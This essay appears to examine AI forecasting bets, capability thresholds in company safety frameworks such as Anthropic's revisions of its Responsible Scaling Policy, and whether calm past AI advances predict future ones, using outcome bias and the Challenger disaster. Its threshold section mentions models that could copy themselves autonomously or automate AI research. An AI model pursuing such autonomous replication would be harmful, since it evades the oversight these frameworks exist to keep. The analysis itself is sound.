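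Christiano first suggested that anyone who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much if Yudkowsky won the bet. One commenter thought 1.05 times was closer to right, because neither man had studied the question for long. Christiano then withdrew his suggestion.

He also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his other beliefs, as Ravi needed to do. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff in AI capabilities might rise from 30% to 50%. Because he stated these numbers beforehand, we can also check that they are consistent. If he gave gold an 8% chance, then a result short of gold should have lowered his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 24%.

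The wording left the deadline unclear. Yudkowsky had mentioned the technical capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest. Before the contest, Christiano posted detailed rules in the discussion of the prediction market question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours, with no partial credit, and a company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best one. These rules addressed several of Tao's later objections before anyone had a result to defend.

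Christiano accepted that he had lost, according to a commenter on his original post. He had said he would change his other beliefs somewhat less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, and neither company's system solved the sixth problem. The commenter who reported that the market had settled added that they had "lost track" of the deeper disagreement behind the bet. The bettors had recorded their numbers carefully, but the views behind those numbers were much harder to recover four years later.

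In June 2022, image generators could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but when a user asked for lipstick on the fox, they tended to put it on the astronaut. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought somewhat better models would fix this, while Vitor thought it would take something close to human-level AI. For their bet, they agreed on five scenes, such as a llama with a bell on its tail, and ten attempts at each.

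Three months later Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that a Google model had drawn three of the scenes. His readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI had its staff grade the pictures. They accepted only one, saying that the bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe and the red basketball was too orange. Alexander withdrew his claim, leaving the bet open.

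In January 2024 Surge's graders accepted only two of the five scenes from a newer model. The result surprised forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), who had given a 90% chance of a win during 2023. A 90% forecast of something that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.81. The forecasters had either overestimated AI or underestimated how strict the graders would be. In June 2025 a version of ChatGPT drew all five scenes, and the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, ruled that Alexander had won.

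Alexander wrote in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) that the result supported his view that understanding consists of matching deeper patterns. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered such instructions in general. The five descriptions had been public for three years, so developers could have trained their models on them. Marcus quickly found others that AI got wrong, including one that asked for a three-headed bear and a bicycle without wheels. Alexander had also reported that the model failed on a longer description of his own.

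Marcus had not changed his criteria, since he had declined to join the bet in 2022 and had written that June that success on particular wordings would not settle the general question. He now predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, but gave no rule for what would count as easy.

Even the size of the stake is uncertain. Surge AI's account of the bet put it at $3,000, and Alexander's 2025 post put it at $100.

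ChatGPT got a D on the economist Bryan Caplan's labour economics exam. Caplan then wrote in *AI Bet!* (2023) that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of their promise. He bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, that no AI would get an A on five of his six most recent exams by 30 January 2029. Caplan grades the exams himself, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, who can replace an unfair exam.

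Three months later GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, an A. Caplan first thought that his blog post had got into the training data, but friends who knew the field told him there was no new training data. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (2023), he wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me". He had expected an even mix of A and B grades by 2029, which would have given Barnett a 7/64 (11%) chance of winning if each exam were an independent coin toss. Caplan now gave himself only a 10 to 15% chance of winning, which implies that he expected an A about 90% of the time.

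That is a large change of mind within three months, but Caplan didn't concede. He had a small reason to wait, because Barnett had paid his $500 at the start and, as Caplan noted, inflation was eroding the value of any repayment. He also kept his general rule about new technology and called this software an exception. The rule had served him well, which made it harder to see when it would fail. Before the bet, he had an unbroken run of wins going back nearly two decades, according to Metaculus' announcement of a series of questions about his wagers.

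In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage was confident enough to give Marcus ten-to-one odds on their bet. He could expect to come out ahead only if he thought his chance of winning was above 10/11, or about 91%. But in January 2025, 54 early forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

The ten tasks include writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. Brundage needs eight to win, so at least one of these three must be among them, and a panel of judges will have to decide what "calibre" means. Because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, the judges may also have to decide whether a proof like the one for the Navier–Stokes problem is the kind of discovery the bettors meant.

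The oldest bet, between Kapor and Kurzweil, has some of the most detailed rules. Three judges each spend two hours exchanging typed messages with the computer and two hours with each of three humans. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it as at least as human as two of the three people. Jones and Bergen used an easier test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). People took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but the conversations lasted only five minutes, so Kurzweil couldn't claim the money on the basis of that result.

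People who lose bets don't always change their minds, but some have admitted they were wrong. In another bet, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu backed longer timelines for AI. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of the two later wrote that his timelines had been "simply too long". He added that when choosing the milestones, he hadn't noticed that existing trends already pointed to a loss. He had therefore misjudged the terms of the bet as well as the pace of AI progress.

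### Thresholds that call for a response

A capability threshold, which some people call a red line, is a level of AI ability, named in advance, that is meant to trigger a specified response. Like a recorded prediction, it is written down beforehand, in this case by people stating what would count as dangerous before they see a machine do it. But a threshold also requires action, which gives the people who wrote it a stronger reason to reinterpret it.

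The largest AI companies have published safety frameworks built on capability thresholds, and they test new models for abilities such as helping people make biological weapons, breaking into computer systems and speeding up AI research. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model rated "high" in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and a model rated "critical" needs them during development as well. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

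In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must never cross, with strong means of enforcement. The organizers suggested examples, such as a ban on giving AI control of nuclear weapons, but left the choice of limits to governments. It would be easy to check whether governments reached an agreement by the deadline, but harder to judge whether a vague agreement with weak enforcement met the demand.

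### How Anthropic revised its thresholds

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model would reach the third level if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines, or if it showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety measures.

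In October 2024 Anthropic changed its rule on autonomy. The ability to survive and copy itself without human help would have automatically triggered stronger safeguards for a model under the old rule, while a similar ability would lead to more testing under the new one. Anthropic also added a separate threshold for models that could do AI research. It wrote that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection, but that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

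In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level's safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold for biological weapons, though it hadn't shown that the model had done so. Eight days before the release, it had narrowed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders trying to steal the model.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause. It said that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company couldn't achieve some of the safeguards for more capable models by itself. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic said it would instead publish safety goals and regular risk reports, and it separated what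 it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Chris Painter of METR, which measures time horizons, worried that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that raised the alarm. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organizers cited the February decision among their reasons. The statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

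Both sides have a point about unilateral promises to pause. If Anthropic paused and its competitors didn't, the world might get equally dangerous models from less careful companies. But a promise to pause is only worth making because pausing will be hard when the time comes, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors.

### Limits that move by design

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that they suggested perplexity as the measure, which shows how well a model predicts text.

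Perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), where p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens that came next. If the model assigned each of those tokens a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. A perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity is attractive as a threshold because it is a number that nobody can reinterpret in hindsight.

Four days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more useful without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

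OpenAI's 2020 scaling curves support his first objection, because they didn't show which abilities would come with better prediction. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity. A company could keep its model above that minimum and still build something the limit was meant to prevent. The five scenes in Alexander's bet had a similar weakness, since a model could draw all of them and still fail on other descriptions.

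### Telling a justified revision from moved goalposts

People should revise a capability threshold when they learn it measures the wrong thing. Hindsight bias makes this hard to do honestly, because an ability that seemed alarming in advance may seem ordinary once a model has it and nothing terrible has happened. The people revising the threshold may then sincerely believe they never thought the ability was very dangerous.

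It helps if people who change a test keep the old wording visible and say whether the model met it. Marcus did this when he accepted that Alexander had won. Anthropic announced its February change openly, so it wasn't moving the goalposts in the sense of hiding that an old test had been passed, but that doesn't show whether the change was wise.

It also matters when a reason is given. Christiano set his detailed rules before the contest, when he couldn't know whom they would favour. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released a model that needed to meet it. The new standard may have been more sensible, but outsiders have good reason to ask why the company hadn't noticed the problem earlier. Its argument about competitors is more credible, because its 2024 policy already included the provision that their behaviour might justify weaker safeguards. Readers can compare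 that provision with what Anthropic did in 2026, including whether it pressed for regulation as promised.

A good reason should also be applied consistently. Tests that are too unreliable to show that a model has crossed a threshold can't rule it out either. Anthropic treated this uncertainty as grounds for more protection in May 2025, then gave it as one of its grounds for dropping a commitment in February 2026. The two decisions are compatible if the company keeps strong safeguards in place whenever it is unsure, and its risk reports should show whether it does.

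Someone other than the people bound by a threshold should decide whether a model has reached it. In 2022 Alexander was sure he had won his bet, and he changed his mind only after outside graders looked at the pictures. A company that writes its own thresholds, runs its own tests and rules on the results is in a weaker position to judge than he was, and it has far more at stake than the $100 he bet.

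OpenAI's proposal would need similar protection, because its limits are supposed to change. If companies agreed now on what evidence of safety would justify raising a limit, and on who would judge it, each increase would follow a rule they had accepted before knowing which model it would allow. Otherwise, a developer whose model had reached the limit would be arguing for an increase with a finished product waiting for release.

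## Whether smooth adjustment to past AI advances predicts future adjustment

When a model passes a capability threshold and no harm follows, people may relax the threshold, or they may conclude more broadly that society will absorb future AI advances without serious disruption. They reason that society absorbed earlier advances this way and that future ones will be similar.

Hindsight bias makes this argument attractive. Someone who now thinks chatbots were bound to turn out fine has forgotten that the outcome was once uncertain, and may see little uncertainty in the next advance either. But the argument could still be sound, so we need to check whether society did absorb the earlier advances and how well that would predict its adjustment to later ones.

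### Getting used to wonders

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a hopeful version of the argument in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He wrote that most people had got used to AI "after some initial shock", and that they soon went from being amazed that it could write a beautiful paragraph to asking when it would write a beautiful novel. He expects people to respond to larger advances in the same way. "If history is any guide, we will figure out new things to do", he wrote, citing the change in jobs after the industrial revolution.

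Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and some things to go badly wrong, but he thinks a much richer world could afford policies that aren't feasible today.

He also describes progress as a curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He points out that a forecast made in 2020 of something close to human-level AI by 2025 would have sounded wilder than those five years turned out to be. This is evidence about how change feels afterwards. Once people have made sense of events, they no longer find them surprising, so the past would probably look flat whether the period was safe or only lucky.

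The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine". Altman's essay offers more reassurance than evidence, but Mowshowitz's claim about the default needs an argument too.

### Slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society a great deal. They distinguish inventing an AI method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them. Each step can only happen so fast, for its own reasons, and most effects on society come only with adoption. They therefore expect the large economic and social effects of AI to take decades, and they call this their median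 outcome without putting a probability on it.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organizational change to determine how quickly AI affects society. But they call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and say that institutions "need serious reforms". They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

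Altman's argument would be much weaker if the past had been less calm than he thinks, but Narayanan and Kapoor's could still hold because it depends on slow adoption.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. Driverless taxis have spread slowly, and Waymo served only 14 American cities by late 2026. Chatbots spread much faster. According to Altman, hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day within three years of its release. Mathematicians also took up AI quickly in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that opening a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a hospital around one, and that the large effects will come only after such reorganization.

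Slow institutions also restrain people who follow rules more than people who break them. A drug company must run clinical trials before it sells an AI-designed drug, but a criminal needs nobody's approval to use AI for fraud. Kapoor and colleagues accept part of this point. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when someone misuses a model.

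Reformers want to remove bottlenecks that delay the benefits of AI, such as slow drug trials. But each bottleneck they remove also leaves other institutions less time to adjust.

Invention could also speed up if AI automated AI research. Kapoor and colleagues have begun to test this possibility and plan to repeat the test as models improve. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written.

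### Whether society has absorbed the earlier advances

Society has adjusted smoothly to an advance if people use it widely, change their habits and institutions to suit it, and keep the harm within limits they would have accepted beforehand. A calm period alone doesn't show this, because the advance may have had little effect so far or people may have been lucky.

Todd's figures suggest that people did about 6% of work tasks with AI at the end of 2025, which is too little to show how the economy would cope with 60%. The number of American radiologists has grown, so radiologists as a group haven't had to adapt to mass displacement. To find evidence of successful adaptation, researchers would have to follow people whose work AI took over and see whether they found other work at similar pay.

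GPT-4 got an A on Bryan Caplan's labour economics exam in 2023. A university could keep setting this kind of exam as homework and see nothing wrong in its grades, which might even rise. It would seem to have adjusted smoothly, although the grades would no longer show what students had learned. A better measure would compare students' results on supervised exams with those of students who took similar exams before chatbots were common.

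Security is harder to judge, because success means that nothing happens. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had passed the company's threshold for biological weapons, and it added safeguards. If nobody ever makes such a weapon with the model's help, that would be successful adaptation only if the safeguards were the reason. The model may instead have been too weak to help, or nobody with the necessary skills may have tried.

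The evidence therefore only partly supports the claim that society has absorbed past advances. These examples show less disruption than some people feared, but they are weak evidence of how well institutions would handle a larger effect.

### What ten calm advances can show

Suppose there have been ten major AI advances and none caused a crisis. If each independently had the same chance *p* of causing one, the chance that none of the ten would was (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

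The upper 95% confidence limit on the risk is 26% per advance, because at any higher risk a run of ten calm advances would have been less than 5% likely. The true risk could be zero, but ten calm advances cannot rule out a risk of 10% or 20%.

| Advances in a row without a crisis | Upper 95% limit on the risk per advance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The answer also depends on what we count. Counting every new model as a separate advance might bring the total to 100 and the limit down to 3%. But many new models are small improvements on the previous one, released to the same users under the same rules. If the first is safe, the next few will probably be safe too, so a hundred such releases give much less information than a hundred independent trials.

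The calculation assumes that the next advance will be like the earlier ones. If a new system can do something dangerous that no earlier system could, even a long record from earlier systems may provide almost no evidence about that danger.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Knowing that things went well can also distort people's judgment of the risks someone took. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students read one version in which the operation succeeded and another, well apart in the questionnaire, in which the man died.

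| Operation and who chose it | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Heart, physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Heart, patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Liver, physician | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Liver, patient | 1.05 | 0.35 |

Across the seven pairs of cases, which also included decisions about medical tests, the students rated decisions 0.70 points higher after a success. Baron and Hershey call this outcome bias. It differs from hindsight bias because the students knew the odds. Someone can remember correctly that a decision carried an 8% risk of death and still judge it more favorably because the patient lived.

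Many of the students remembered their rating of the matching case and repeated it, which probably hid part of the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* by showing each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. The effects were large, from d = 0.77 to d = 1.1. At d = 0.77, a random person who read about a success would give a higher rating than a random person who read about a failure about 71% of the time. Even people who said that outcomes shouldn't count were influenced by them (d = 0.64), though the confidence interval was wide, from 0.21 to 1.08.

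As Baron and Hershey accept, outcomes sometimes deserve weight when people don't know the odds. Nobody knows the odds that an AI advance will cause a crisis, so a calm outcome should lower our estimate of those odds a little. People are wrong to also treat it as proof that the developers were careful enough, because a company can release a poorly tested model without causing harm.

### Near-misses

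A good outcome can be due to luck alone. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, but gave a different rating to the manager whose mission failed.

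In further studies, people who knew about a near-miss chose riskier options than people who didn't. They felt safer, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Asking people for that probability could therefore miss the increased feeling of safety that affects their choices.

Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found the same pattern with floods and hurricanes, according to Newswise. People who had escaped flood damage by chance bought less insurance than others, and some bought none. People who had escaped a hurricane by luck were less willing to evacuate for the next one. Specialists in risk and natural disasters behaved like the general public. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* (2026) similarly reports that California residents who had suffered little damage in the Loma Prieta earthquake tended to expect little damage from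 later threats.

A near-miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they understand it. In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes near-misses that people see as disasters they avoided, which tend to make them complacent, from those they see as disasters that almost happened. People who have heard how close the harm came are more likely to prepare for the next hazard.

Not every study finds that near-losses affect individuals. In a market experiment, *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) found that near-losses changed the supply of and demand for insurance when people had to guess what others would do, but didn't change how individuals valued insurance on their own. Much of the other evidence comes from choices about imaginary storms and missions, which may differ from the choices people make when their own house is at risk.

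Organizations can grow complacent too. According to Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business, Dillon, Tinsley and Peter Madsen argue in a study of airlines that "success tends to breed complacency" because managers settle into routines and put less effort into finding ways to improve safety. An AI company whose last five models caused no trouble might shorten its tests of the sixth.

### The Challenger launch

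The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced this process at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

Engineers found a damaged O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, but the shuttle came home safely, and the engineers calculated that the joint could tolerate some erosion. When shuttles came back from later flights with more damage, they accepted that too. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". In her account, managers followed NASA's procedures, and each decision looked reasonable given the one before. She rejects the common view that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to their schedule.

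The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the engineers' own managers overruled them. The presidential commission on the accident later examined the O-rings from all earlier flights. Heat had damaged them on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above. The air was about 36°F (2°C) when Challenger took off.

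Twenty-four shuttle flights had returned safely before the Challenger disaster. Even if all the flights had been alike, that record could not have ruled out a risk of up to 12% per flight, and none had taken off in such cold. NASA had made a similar mistake before the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, when many people thought pure oxygen in the cabin was safe because the Mercury and Gemini spacecraft had used it without a fire.

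We remember these cases because they ended in disaster. Other organizations have presumably been right to accept small departures from a design, but those cases get little attention. Challenger shows how a run of successes can hide a growing danger, but we can't use it to estimate how often that happens.

### Why the record still counts

Past adjustment is still evidence about future adjustment. Suppose someone thinks every AI advance carries the same risk of a crisis, and that this risk is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. Her estimate for the first advance is therefore 11%. The chance of ten advances in a row without a crisis is 82% if the risk is 2%, and 11% if it is 20%. After seeing ten such advances, she should be 88% confident in the lower figure, and her estimate for the next advance should fall to about 4%.

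If she suspects the next advance might be of a new kind, she should give the record less weight. If she puts the chance that the earlier advances are irrelevant to it at 30%, her estimate would be about 6%.

Predictions of harm from AI, like predictions of AI progress, sometimes fail. Daniel Kokotajlo predicted a surge in AI propaganda that didn't happen as he described, and hospitals still need more radiologists ten years after Geoffrey Hinton advised against training them. People who treat every advance as the start of a catastrophe should lose credibility when the catastrophe doesn't come.

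People who gave a crisis a modest probability should lose much less credibility than people who confidently predicted one. If the risk were 5% per advance, there would be about a 60% chance of ten advances passing without a crisis. Someone who had correctly warned of a 5% risk each time would probably still look like an alarmist after those ten advances.

False alarms don't always make people ignore the next warning. In 1996, many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. A study that Dillon describes found that this false alarm had only a minor effect on their decisions about whether to evacuate for Hurricane Fran later that year.

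### Speed, breadth and reversibility

How well past adjustment predicts adjustment to a new AI advance depends mainly on how fast the advance spreads, how much of life it affects at once, and whether people can undo their mistakes.

| Advance | Speed | Breadth | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Immediate, but few people had to respond | One board game | Players could ignore it |
| Driverless taxis | 14 American cities, six years after public rides began | Mainly driving | A city or company can take the cars off the road |
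| Chatbots | Hundreds of millions of daily users within three years | Many kinds of office work and study | Schools and employers can change their rules, but people can't easily go back to a world without them |
| A model that could help make a biological weapon | One malicious user would be enough | Potentially everyone | Nobody can undo the deaths |

Speed matters because adjustment takes time. Suppose AI displaces 1% of workers each year and each needs two years to retrain. About 2% of the workforce would be retraining at any moment, which a country could probably manage. If AI displaced 10% a year, about 20% would be retraining, even if everyone eventually found a good job. A country whose training programmes coped well at the slower rate could not assume they would cope at the faster one. Altman expects progress to keep accelerating, which weakens his comparison with the past.

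The breadth of an advance matters because people who lose one kind of work usually move to another. Farm workers could move to factories because machines had not taken over factory work at the same time. An advance that affected most office jobs at once would leave workers fewer jobs to move to. Altman answers that people care about other people and not much about machines, so they will go on wanting things from each other. This desire may well protect nurses and musicians, but it is less likely to protect accountants.

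Reversibility may matter most, because people often adjust by making mistakes and correcting them. Altman relies on this when he writes that society will make plenty of mistakes but "learn and adapt quickly". A university that sets a bad exam can set a better one next year, and Waymo could pull its cars back from freeways after several safety incidents. Nobody can recall a powerful model once its developers have published its parameters and thousands of people have copied them. For that kind of advance, a good record of correcting earlier mistakes is little reason for confidence, and most precautions have to come before the release.
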